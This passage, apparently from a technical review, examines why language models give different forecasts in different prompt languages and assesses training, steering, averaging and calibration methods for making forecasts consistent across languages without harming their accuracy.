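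| Model | Same everywhere | Well-documented facts about a place | Facts found mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 / 75.5 | 86.4 / 81.7 | 75.2 / 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 86.1 / 82.5 | 72.5 / 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 / 76.0 | 83.3 / 82.2 | 67.0 / 60.8 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 64.3 / 71.6 | 62.7 / 72.6 | 43.1 / 45.1 |

The first three models did better in the original language even on questions with no local content, possibly because the English translations, which GPT-5.5 produced and nobody fully checked, lost some of the meaning. Subtracting this advantage from the advantage on other questions gives a rough estimate of how much language affects recall. The effect is within about 1 point of zero for well-documented facts and 5 to 6 points for facts from local sources. The estimate for local sources could be too high because translation may lose more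 meaning in those questions, since the name of a folk instrument is harder to translate than an equation.

Like most of the open models, Qwen did better in English on all three kinds of question, so which language gives better results depends on the model.

The effect of the prompt's language also varies among countries that share a language. Asking in Spanish helped more than average with questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average with questions about Panama and Uruguay. For 13.6% of the questions about particular places, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. If a forecast depends on the answer to such a question, a model might give the same probability in both languages because it has no useful information in either.

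### Why facts stay in one language

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fact learned in one language becomes available in another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and added documents about them to the training text of new models. Some facts appeared only in English, some only in Arabic and some in both, up to 1,000 times in each language.

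They then related accuracy on the questions in language A to the number of documents about each fact in both languages:

accuracy = α + β_A *N*_A + β_B *N*_B.

Here *N*_A and *N*_B are the numbers of documents, and each β is the gain in accuracy per document. The transfer score is 100 × β_B/β_A. A score of 100% means a document in the other language is as useful as one in the language of the question, and 0% means it is no use.

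For English and Arabic, the score was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. At 0.9%, about 110 Arabic documents help as much as one English document.

To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own tokens. The transfer score was −2.6%, effectively no transfer. Separate tokens can therefore block transfer even when grammar, culture and subject matter are the same. When the researchers made each token share half of its internal representation with its counterpart in the other copy, the score rose to 82.7%.

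Real languages also differ in other ways. Replacing Arabic words with English words of the same meaning, while keeping the Arabic word order, raised the score only from 0.9% to 12.6%. The models were small and had no post-training, so these figures do not apply directly to commercial systems.

*Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (Lasik, Dušek and Lango, 2026) reports that finished models cannot retrieve much of what they learned from English sources when asked in other languages. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) found that a difference in script predicts such failures better than a difference in language or language family. Giving the model the key names in their original language helped most when the scripts differed. If this applies to forecasts, a model may more easily use Portuguese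 reports about the Banco Central do Brasil when the question is in English, which shares a script with Portuguese, than when it is in Chinese.

### Weaker confidence and misread questions

A model that answers wrongly in a second language may still have access to the fact. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked when Kreeda Bharti, an organisation with a Wikipedia page only in Hindi, was established. A model with no access to the fact should guess almost any year, but the answers in other languages were spread around the correct year, 1992.

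Piratla and colleagues repeated such questions ten times with five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between languages shrank as they combined more answers. They estimate that about 90% of the questions in this test showed no systematic difference between languages. That percentage is approximate because they compared numerical summaries of the answers' meaning, but it is evidence against the idea that models can usually recall a fact in only one language.

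The result seems to conflict with the very low transfer scores that Gaber and colleagues reported. But the models are very different, and a fact with a Wikipedia page in only one language may still appear in other languages elsewhere on the web, whereas Gaber and colleagues knew exactly which languages each of their facts had appeared in.

Combining answers works less well for probabilities. Piratla and colleagues assume that a model ranks the possible answers in the same order in both languages, but that the differences between their scores are smaller in its weaker language. Suppose a model gives Yes a token probability of 90% in English, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the difference in scores is half as large in Chinese, the odds fall to the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, and the probability falls to 75%. Yes is the most common answer in both languages, but repeating the runs in Chinese will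 not raise the 75% to 90%.

Weaker confidence of this kind moves a forecast towards 50% and never past it. It therefore cannot explain a change from 30% to 60%.

The model may also misread the question. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, gave three models short texts in 12 languages, each followed by a question. For example, after "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", the models had to say whether Mary had deceived Lucy. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time in Spanish, 82% in English and 59% in Japanese, while native speakers were right at least 94% of the time in every language. The models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but a forecasting question with a deadline, an exception and a negative is harder to read than this example. To check for misreading, a researcher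 can ask the model to state what would count as Yes before it gives a probability. If the statements match across languages but the forecasts differ, a simple misreading is an unlikely cause.

### Whether models work in English internally

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which each of its layers changes in turn. After the last layer, an output step converts the numbers into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply that output step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there, a method called the logit lens.

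In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) examined the middle layers of four open models. When Llama 3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for water, lake and sun appeared in English in the middle layers and in French only later. Small grammatical words such as "le" and "du" did not appear in English first. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of the words Gemma 2 produced, but for only 41% of those produced by Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages. Schut and colleagues could also change a sentence's topic more reliably with internal adjustments calculated from English text than with ones calculated from text in the sentence's own language.

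The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. It applies the model's output step to earlier layers, but that step fits the last layer, so the resulting words can be misleading. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, read the same internal states in three ways. They found the most English with the logit lens. They found much less with a version that first learns a correction for each layer, and with a method that ignores words and compares the states with those typical of each language. The corrected version may understate English, because it learns to predict the model's final state, which produces text in the language of the answer.

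In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) found firmer evidence that languages share concepts inside a model. They recorded a small model's internal numbers for a word such as "mill" while it translated the word between several pairs of languages. They then inserted the average of these numbers into a different task, such as translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model writes *moulin*, the French for "mill", the inserted numbers carry a meaning that does not depend on the languages they came from. For most language pairs, this worked at least as well as simply asking the model to translate "mill". The shared concepts appeared early in training, though some languages were connected to them better than others.

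A model's concepts depend partly on the languages it was trained on. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained on English and a second language with models trained only on English. Adding the second language changed how the models represented English concepts such as "wedding dress", and this change was larger than the differences among the English-only models. An English forecast may therefore depend slightly on the other languages in the training data.

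A model may use the same concept of an interest rate in every language, yet recall what Brazil's central bank did last month in only some of them. If a model did all its work in English, it would draw on the same knowledge whatever the language of the question, and only translation errors would make its answers differ. The frontier models' better recall of local facts in local languages is evidence against this. Comparing models would also test the idea. If working internally in English affects forecasts, models that do so more should show smaller differences between their Chinese and English forecasts.

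### The language of the model's reasoning

Researchers can influence the language of a model's written reasoning more directly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compared two methods on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The first is to instruct the model to reason in the language of the question. The second is to write the opening words of the reasoning in that language and let the model continue. The table gives Qwen3-14B's accuracy and, in brackets, the share of its reasoning that was in the language of the question.

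| Language | Instruction only | Opening words supplied |
|---|---|---|
| English | 77% (96%) | 71% (96%) |
| Chinese | 71% (67%) | 70% (90%) |
| German | 74% (1%) | 64% (89%) |
| Korean | 69% (0%) | 62% (98%) |
| Swahili | 48% (2%) | 24% (96%) |

An instruction alone did not make the model reason in German, Korean or Swahili. Supplying the opening words of its reasoning did, but lowered its accuracy. Part of the loss comes from supplying those words, because accuracy also fell by 6 points in English, where the language of reasoning did not change. The German and Korean losses were only slightly larger than the English loss, but the Swahili loss was four times the English one.

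Reasoning in the language of the question does not always reduce accuracy. When the larger Qwen3-32B did so, its accuracy fell from 76% to 67% in German but rose from 58% to 73% in Hindi and from 64% to 77% in Portuguese.

The effect of language also depends on the task. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that accuracy was more even across languages when models reasoned in English, and that the advantage of English was much larger for difficult science questions than for school mathematics. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning in the user's language lowered accuracy on tasks that needed many steps but raised it on questions about local culture. A forecast can require both local knowledge and reasoning in many steps. For example, a model might recall a Korean party's alliances better in Korean but calculate its chance of a majority better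 in English.

A model can be equally accurate in two languages without its answers in them agreeing. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measured agreement in the same way as *MultiLoKo* and found it higher between related languages, such as English and German, than between one of them and an unrelated language. This was true for both methods of controlling the reasoning.

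The language of reasoning cannot be the only cause, because accuracy still depended on the language of the question when the model received identical reasoning. To test whether it causes a gap between forecasts, the researcher could ask the Brazil question in Chinese and in English, and start the model's reasoning in English both times. If the Chinese forecast falls from 60% to 30% and the English one stays at 30%, the language of reasoning probably caused the gap. If the Chinese forecast stays at 60%, something else caused it.

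### Guessing who is asking

A model may use the language of a question as a clue to the user's nationality and imitate how someone from that country would answer. Lu, Song and Zhang's persona instruction fits this explanation, but it specified whom to imitate, and a forecaster wants to know how the model answers without such an instruction.

A researcher can vary the language and the user's country separately. In each language, some prompts would include a statement such as "I live in China" or "I live in the United States", without telling the model to adopt that person's view. Others would name no country. The invented forecasts below show the results for the Brazil question if only the language affected the forecast, and if only the user's country did.

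| Prompt | The model adapts to the user | The model cannot retrieve the same facts |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 30% | 30% |
| English, "I live in China" | 60% | 30% |
| Chinese, no country named | 60% | 60% |
| Chinese, "I live in the United States" | 30% | 60% |
| Chinese, no country named, with all the relevant facts supplied | 60% | 30% |

In the second row, the language stays the same and the nationality changes. A researcher can instead keep the nationality the same and change the language by writing "I live in Canada" in both the English and the Chinese prompt. If the forecasts still differ, the difference cannot come from a guess about nationality, unless the model ignores the statement.

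The last row is necessary because naming a country might also make a model more likely to use facts about it. If "I live in China" makes the model draw on Chinese news, the English forecast will change even though the model is not imitating anyone. Supplying the same facts in every prompt removes most of that effect.

Another option is to state in the Chinese prompt that it was translated from English. This weakens the link between language and nationality without mentioning a country. If a model adapts to its user, its forecasts should also change more in Japanese than in Spanish, other things being equal, because Japanese is much stronger evidence of where the user lives.

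### What each cause predicts

Three questions would help tell the causes apart. The first is whether the sitting mayor of a particular town will win re-election, asked in English and in the local language. The second is whether next year will be the warmest on record worldwide. The third is whether an invented bakery will survive its first year, with all the available facts in the prompt. The predictions in the table are inferences from the studies above, not results.

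| Cause | Local election | Global temperature record | Invented bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts missing or hard to retrieve | A large gap that shrinks when both prompts contain the same local news | Little or no gap, because many languages report the same measurements | No gap |
| Slanted training text | A higher chance for the mayor in the local language if the state controls the media and supports the mayor | Little gap, unless the media in one language cast doubt on warming | Little or no gap |
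| Weaker confidence in one language | A forecast closer to 50% in the weaker language | The same | The same |
| Internal processing close to English | A small gap where local terms have no good English equivalent | Little or no gap | Little or no gap |
| Language of reasoning | A gap that disappears when the model reasons in one language | The same, and probably larger if the forecast needs calculation | The same |
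| Guess about the user | A gap that follows the stated nationality and remains after adding news | Little gap, unless the model expects people in one country to doubt the records | A gap if the model expects people in one country to be more hopeful about new businesses |

A gap in the local election forecasts alone would not show which cause is responsible, because any of them could produce it. The bakery is more informative. If the model's forecasts about it differ by 10 points between languages, missing facts cannot be the main reason, since the model has nothing to recall about that bakery.

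Sun and Wang's invented stories come closest to this test. The average gap they found was near zero, which is evidence against a large general effect of reasoning language or of guesses about the user. But they told the models to assume nothing about cultural background, which could have stopped the models from adapting to a Chinese user, so the bakery question should omit that instruction.

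## Training and prompting for consistent forecasts

A developer can train a model to give the same answers in every language. A user who cannot retrain the model can change the prompt, translate the question or average several answers. Researchers have tested most of these methods on questions with known answers, so working out their effect on forecasts takes some calculation.

### Rewarding agreement between languages

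Liu and colleagues, whose definition of consistency ignores differences in sharpness between two sets of answers, use it as the basis of a training method called penalized consistency optimization (PCO). For English and Chinese, it works as follows:

1. Take a question in English and its Chinese translation.
2. Translate each possible English answer into Chinese, and calculate how likely the original model is to give that answer to the Chinese question.
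3. Reward the new model for English answers whose translations are likely in Chinese.
4. Penalize it for drifting away from the original model's English answers.
5. Do the same for answers in Chinese.

For the English half, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

KL(π ‖ ρ) − β₁ Σ π(*y* | *x*) ln ρ(*y*′ | *x*′).

Here ρ is the original model and π is the new one. The English question is *x*, a possible answer is *y*, and *x*′ and *y*′ are their Chinese translations. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π ln(π/ρ), which is zero when the two models give the same distribution of answers and grows as their distributions become more different. The second term is the reward, and β₁ sets how much the Chinese answers count.

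If translation is exact and reversible, the two terms combine into a single divergence, which is smallest when

π*(*y* | *x*) = ρ(*y* | *x*) · ρ(*y*′ | *x*′)^β₁ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β₁ = 1, training multiplies the original English and Chinese probabilities of each answer and rescales the results. The Chinese half has its own weight, β₂. If both weights are 1, the two languages end up with the same distribution.

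Running PCO directly takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate new answers at every step. The formula gives the best result in advance, so Liu and colleagues also propose direct consistency optimization (DCO), which needs less. DCO calculates the target from the original model's probabilities and adjusts the new model's scores to match. For most of their experiments, they sampled two candidate answers per question, in both languages, and did not use labels showing which answers were right.

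### Results on multiple-choice questions

Liu and colleagues trained models in 12 languages at once on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They compared DCO with three other methods. Supervised training shows the model the right answers, and preference training teaches it to prefer a right answer to a wrong one. CALM trains the model to prefer the answer it gives most often across the languages.

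The table shows the results for Llama 3.1-8B. Consistency is the ranking measure RankC, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Uses correct answers? | Consistency | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 60.9 | 57.3 | 45.8 |
| Supervised | Yes | +4.3 | +6.7 | +5.9 |
| Preference | Yes | +10.1 | +8.0 | +8.8 |
| Preference, then DCO | Yes | +13.8 | +7.3 | +8.9 |
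| CALM | No | +3.0 | −2.2 | −5.0 |
| DCO | No | +9.4 | +7.5 | +7.6 |

DCO, which uses no correct answers, did nearly as well as preference training. But Llama's gains were among the largest. Qwen3-14B was more consistent to begin with, and DCO raised its consistency by 2.7 points, its English accuracy by 0.4 and its accuracy in other languages by 1.3.

Liu and colleagues write that preference training followed by DCO gave the highest consistency for every model, but in their results Aya-Expanse-8B gained more from DCO alone (5.3 points) than from the combination (3.1). They suggest that CALM did badly because languages the models handle poorly made its vote less reliable. They had already left out the two weakest, Swahili and Yoruba, but Llama's accuracy in Hindi was still only 35%.

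After DCO training on 390 microeconomics questions, Qwen2.5-14B was about 11 points more consistent in other subjects, including anatomy and mathematics. DCO could therefore also change a model's forecasts, even if the training data contained no forecasts.

### Favouring one language

The weights β₁ and β₂ control which language changes more. Liu and colleagues keep β₁ × β₂ at 1. With β₁ = 0.1 for English and β₂ = 10 for Swahili, the English answers stay close to the originals and the Swahili answers move towards the English ones. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, and the consistency after training. Before training, consistency was 49.4 for English and Swahili and 45.7 for English and Yoruba.

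| Weights | English | Swahili | Consistency | English | Yoruba | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −4.8 | +2.3 | 59.2 | −15.9 | −1.2 | 57.2 |
| Favour the African language | −11.7 | +0.2 | 59.5 | −20.0 | −1.2 | 55.4 |
| Favour English | Slightly higher | +4.2 | 56.6 | +3.0 | +1.4 | 51.7 |

With equal weights, English and Yoruba forecasts became much more consistent but accuracy fell in both languages, so the consistency score alone would have made this training look successful.

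The drop in English also complicates Liu and colleagues' explanation of why accuracy usually rises. When Qwen2.5-14B answered wrongly, it tended to spread its probability over several options. Multiplying one language's distribution by a nearly even one changes it little, so the result mostly follows the more confident language, which is usually right. But if the model's probabilities in Yoruba had been nearly even, its English accuracy would hardly have changed, so either the model was often confident and wrong in Yoruba, or the training did not reach its target.

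### What the training would do to a forecast

Suppose a researcher reads a forecast from the token probabilities of Yes and No. If the model gives Yes 60% in English and 70% in Chinese, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33. Under Liu and colleagues' formula with equal weights, training multiplies these odds to give 3.5, so the forecast becomes 78% in both languages, higher than either original forecast. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment.

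A normalized geometric mean would multiply the odds and take the square root, which gives odds of 1.87, or a probability of 65%. The table compares the two methods.

| English before | Chinese before | Both after training | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 39% | 44% |
| 60% | 70% | 78% | 65% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 3% | 14% |

In the third row, training changes the forecast even though the languages already agree. If twelve languages all started at 60% and every weight were set to 1, the forecast would rise to 99%.

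Multiplying two forecasters' odds makes sense if both start from 50% and have independent evidence. If each has found a separate reason to expect a rate cut, the two reasons together justify more confidence than either alone. But one model's English and Chinese forecasts rest largely on the same evidence, so multiplying their odds counts that shared evidence twice.

Agreement can therefore damage calibration. If events with original forecasts of 60% and 70% happen 65% of the time, each original forecast is off by 5 points, which adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. The trained forecast of 78% adds 0.016, more than six times as much. Multiple-choice accuracy and RankC would not show this problem, because both depend only on the order of the answers.

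Unequal weights do not solve the problem. With weights of 0.1 for English and 10 for Chinese, forecasts of 60% and 70% become 62% and 99%. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the new forecasts are still perfectly consistent.

A developer could avoid the double counting by replacing the reward in PCO with a second Kullback–Leibler penalty, for drifting away from the translated answers. With equal weights, the best result would be the geometric mean, so a forecast that started at 60% in both languages would stay there.

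Written percentages behave differently, because the method multiplies the probabilities of pieces of text. Suppose the model writes "60%" in 80% of its English answers, "70%" in 80% of its Chinese answers, and "65%" in the rest of both. Only "65%" is possible in both languages, so the trained model would always write that. This is a reasonable compromise, but its answers would no longer show how much its forecasts used to vary. Liu and colleagues tested neither kind of forecast.

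### Steering answers towards another language

Researchers can sometimes change a model's answers without retraining it. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B questions in English and tried to get the answers it would give if asked in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many questions, such as the nationality of a person with two passports, had more than one defensible answer.

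Manev compared three approaches. The first instructed the model to answer from the perspective of someone who speaks the target language. The second was activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state while it answers. The third used preference training to produce an adapter, a small add-on to the model.

All three methods usually worked. In one comparison, the distance between the English and German answers fell from 0.52 to 0.40 with the instruction, 0.44 with steering and 0.46 with the adapter, on a scale from 0 to 1.

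The methods had very different side effects. On ordinary facts that needed no correction, one version of the Bulgarian steering made scores worse for 182 subjects and better for 36. The instruction and the adapter changed these answers very little. But on a separate set of everyday cultural choices, Gemma picked the option typical of the target country 33% of the time without the instruction and 86% with it, while steering and the adapter left the rate at about 33%.

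This broad effect is a disadvantage in forecasting, as it is with the instruction to answer as an average person in China. Manev's methods also move English answers towards those in the other language, regardless of which answers are more accurate. That is acceptable when both answers are defensible, but a question such as whether a central bank will cut its rate has only one correct answer. Manev did not test forecasts.

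### Answering through several languages

Diskind and colleagues use other languages to find facts, without asking the model to imitate anyone. In their method, cross-lingual exploration, the model works on a question in one or more languages and then answers in the language of the question. On widely covered facts, accuracy was 55% when the model answered directly, 66% when it worked through English, and 70% when it chose the language itself.

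Some of the improvement could come from the extra computation, so Diskind and colleagues also had the model reason about each question 13 times in its original language. The most common answer was right 61% of the time, compared with 72% when each of the 13 attempts used a different language. Using different languages therefore helped much more than repetition.

Asking the model to switch languages within a single attempt brought no benefit. In 99% of the cases Diskind and colleagues examined, the answer stayed the same after the first switch. A forecaster who wants to use several languages should therefore run a separate attempt in each.

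The method also made answers agree across languages more often than its higher accuracy would explain. The test behind that result uses this formula:

expected agreement = Σ *P*₀(agree | *s*) · *P*₁(*s*).

Here *s* is the state of a pair of answers, *P*₀ comes from the original method, and *P*₁ comes from the new one. The invented figures below show how this works for the three possible states.

| State | How often answers agree, original method | Share of pairs, original method | Share of pairs, new method |
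|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 95% | 40% | 60% |
| One right | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The original method gives an overall agreement of 48.5%, and the change in accuracy alone would raise it to 64%. If the new method's agreement is actually 70%, accuracy explains 15.5 points of the increase and leaves an excess of 6 points. The real excess for the 13-language vote was also 6 points, and it was 4.3 points when the model could freely choose one language. Two statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that accuracy explained the whole increase.

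The excess is not necessarily an improvement. Two right answers nearly always agree, and a right answer rarely agrees with a wrong one, so most of the excess probably comes from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Voting could easily cause this, because English and Chinese versions of a question that both go through the same 13 languages will tend to reach the same answer, whether or not it is right.

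These experiments tested factual questions, so the procedure would have to change slightly for forecasts. A forecaster would average the probabilities instead of taking a vote, because there is no right answer to find before the event. The model could also use its chosen language only to collect facts and then make the forecast in English.

### Simpler ways to reduce the gap

The next table compares four measures that need no retraining.

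| Measure | What it fixes | Main cost | Tried on forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate every question into one language | Effects of the language of the question | Translation errors, and facts that are easier to recall in the original language | Apparently not as a remedy |
| Supply the same evidence | Differences in what the model recalls | Finding, choosing and translating the evidence | Yes, to compare two models |
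| Average forecasts over languages | Different answers for different users | At least one run per language | Over prompts and models, but apparently not over languages |
| Rescale the probabilities in each language | Too much or too little confidence | Several hundred resolved questions per language | Apparently not by language |

**Translation.** English is a good choice of common language because translating questions into it could improve both accuracy and calibration. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that give a probability for each option in a list. Every model was less accurate in all 13 other languages than in English, by 3.5 percentage points on average, while its confidence fell by only 1.8 points. But frontier models recall facts from local sources better in the local language, so translation might hurt forecasts about a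 Korean mayor more than forecasts about Brazil's central bank.

Supplying Chinese news summaries largely removed the gap between ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's forecasts for Chinese companies. More generally, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that providing retrieved news raised accuracy on forecasting questions by 9% to 18%. To help users of every language equally, a system would have to search in several languages and give everyone the same articles.

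If that collection is in English, the model may start to write in English too. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) describes this problem and trains models with a reward for staying in the user's language. A Korean reader would still understand "30%" the same way, but might get an explanation in English or a mixture of languages. Even with the same evidence, the model may also reason about it differently in different languages.

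**Averaging.** If a model forecasts 30% in English, 45% in Arabic and 60% in Chinese, its developer can give everyone the mean, 45%. The mean's Brier score is 0.015 better than the average score of the three forecasts, whether or not the event happens. It can still be worse than the best of the three. If such events happen 30% of the time, a user who always asks in English would get better forecasts without averaging.

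Lee, Yang and colleagues note in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that many forecasting systems already combine answers from different prompts or models. Adding translated prompts to such systems would be a small technical change.

Averaging forecasts across paraphrases can leave them just as inconsistent, as an example from Paleka and colleagues shows. Suppose a model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase of it, and 70% for a paraphrase of that paraphrase. If the system averages the forecast for each question with the forecast for its own paraphrase, the first two forecasts become about 55% and 65%, still 10 points apart. The same could happen if a system translated each user's question afresh. To give everyone the same forecast, the system has to recognize when users are asking the same question and average over one fixed set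 of translations.

Paleka and colleagues' self-adjusting forecaster worked in a similar way. It used GPT-4o-mini and adjusted the answers in up to four rounds. Forecasts became more consistent on the rules used to adjust them, such as agreement between paraphrases, but not reliably on other rules. Accuracy did not reliably improve.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every forecast by a number fitted to past results. If the number is 2, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%. Du and colleagues fitted a separate number for each language on 500 questions with known answers, which reduced the average calibration error outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%. Fitting on only 50 questions brought no improvement. Applying the English number to the other languages made the models underconfident in them by 2.1 points on average.

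For two of the 25 models, rescaling made calibration much worse. Even when rescaling works, it corrects a model's general tendency, not individual forecasts. If a model gives one bank 30% in English and 60% in Chinese, and another bank the reverse, no single adjustment to its Chinese forecasts can make both pairs match.

### Training on what actually happened

A developer can also reward the model for accurate forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model gave a probability for each event, and its reward was the negative Brier score. Answers without a usable number received −1 in one version and −0.25 (the reward for answering 50%) in another.

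Training of this kind has worked on real forecasting questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several rewards on 965 questions the model had not seen in training. With every reward, the trained model had a lower Brier score and better calibration than the original. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated.

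*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used about 50,000 questions based on news for training and found that rewarding only correct answers led to poor calibration. For open-ended questions, such as who will win an election, the best reward combined accuracy with the Brier score. Training on yes-or-no questions used the Brier score alone.

No published version of this training appears to put the same questions to a model in many languages. In principle, this would be simple to do. The model would forecast each event in English, Chinese, Arabic and Korean, and receive a separate reward for each answer. If it recalled the same facts in every language, the best forecast would be the same in each, so agreement would follow from accuracy. If it recalled less in Korean, the reward would favour a more cautious Korean forecast. If 60% was already right in two languages, the reward would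 not favour moving to 69%.

Lee and colleagues describe three difficulties with training on outcomes:

- **Noise.** A sensible forecast of 30% earns a poor reward whenever the event happens, and similar events may be rare.
- **Memory.** Questions about events before the training cut-off are of limited use, because the model may already know what happened.
- **Luck.** A model can earn a good reward on a Yes-or-No question with bad reasoning.

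Translation does little to reduce the noise. Asking 1,000 questions in ten languages produces 10,000 rewards, but still only 1,000 outcomes.

The closest evidence on several languages comes from Du and colleagues, who also ran 81 training experiments on tasks with known answers. Adding a penalty for inconsistency between languages made no clear difference compared with ordinary training on the right answers. They tested only one kind of penalty on one set of tasks, but the result gives developers a reason to try training for accuracy first.

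Skills learned in English sometimes carried over to other languages. Training one model on mathematics and other tasks in English raised its accuracy on Tamil mathematics from 56% to 84%, even though the training data contained no Tamil mathematics. But the same training lowered its accuracy from 94% to 67% on a Tamil task that involved judging whether a text was relevant to a query. A developer who trains a forecaster on English questions would therefore have to test it in every language in which it will be used.

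Those tests should use questions written or translated by people. Du and colleagues gave the models the same test items translated by people and by a language model, and accuracy was higher on the machine translation in all 23 comparisons. On a reading test, accuracy averaged 97.7% on the machine translation, 94.1% on the human translation and 98.8% in English. Researchers who rely on machine translation could conclude that training has nearly closed the gap with English when users would still see it.

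### Spreading errors and losing variety

Most models are strongest in English, so critics can object that consistency training spreads English mistakes to every other language. This objection clearly applies to some methods, such as the one in *Align to the Pivot* (2026), which concerns mathematics problems. It gives a full reward when the model's answer in another language matches its own English answer, and a tenth of that reward when the answers differ. A model that repeats an English mistake in Korean therefore gets a larger reward than one that corrects it.

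The method treats accuracy in English as the upper limit for other languages. That may be reasonable for mathematics, but it is wrong for facts that models recall better in the local language. If a model can recall a Korean party's alliances only in Korean, training it to copy its English forecasts would remove useful information from the Korean ones.

Liu and colleagues' results show that errors can also spread in the other direction. With equal weights, training with Swahili or Yoruba made the English answers worse. Favouring English prevented this, but it changed 54% of the Swahili answers and raised accuracy by only 4.2 points, so many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one.

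A developer can combine the answers from all languages instead of choosing a dominant one. One of the rewards in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* encourages the model's answer in each language to match the combined answer from every language, so the English answer can be overruled. This does not help when the model can access the relevant fact in only one language. On facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested, Diskind and colleagues found that a method that also considered minority answers did slightly better (a gain of 16.0 points) than a simple majority vote (15.3 points).

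Consistency training could also remove the variety that makes averaging useful, since averaging helps only if the forecasts have different errors. Suppose a model's English and Chinese forecasts typically miss the true probability by 10 points, in unrelated directions. Either forecast alone adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, while their average adds 0.005. If training makes the Chinese forecasts copy the English ones, averaging no longer helps, and the addition stays at 0.01. If training instead teaches the model to give the average in both languages, users get the better forecast from a single run.

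Even a good average hides the original disagreement. Suppose the model gives 30% for the Brazilian rate cut in English, where it retrieves the fact that the bank has just raised its rate three times, and 60% in Chinese, where it doesn't. If the firm's two analysts compare their numbers, they have a reason to check the bank's recent decisions. After training with equal weights, both would see 39%. The Chinese forecast would be better than before and the English one probably worse, but neither analyst would see any sign that something was wrong.
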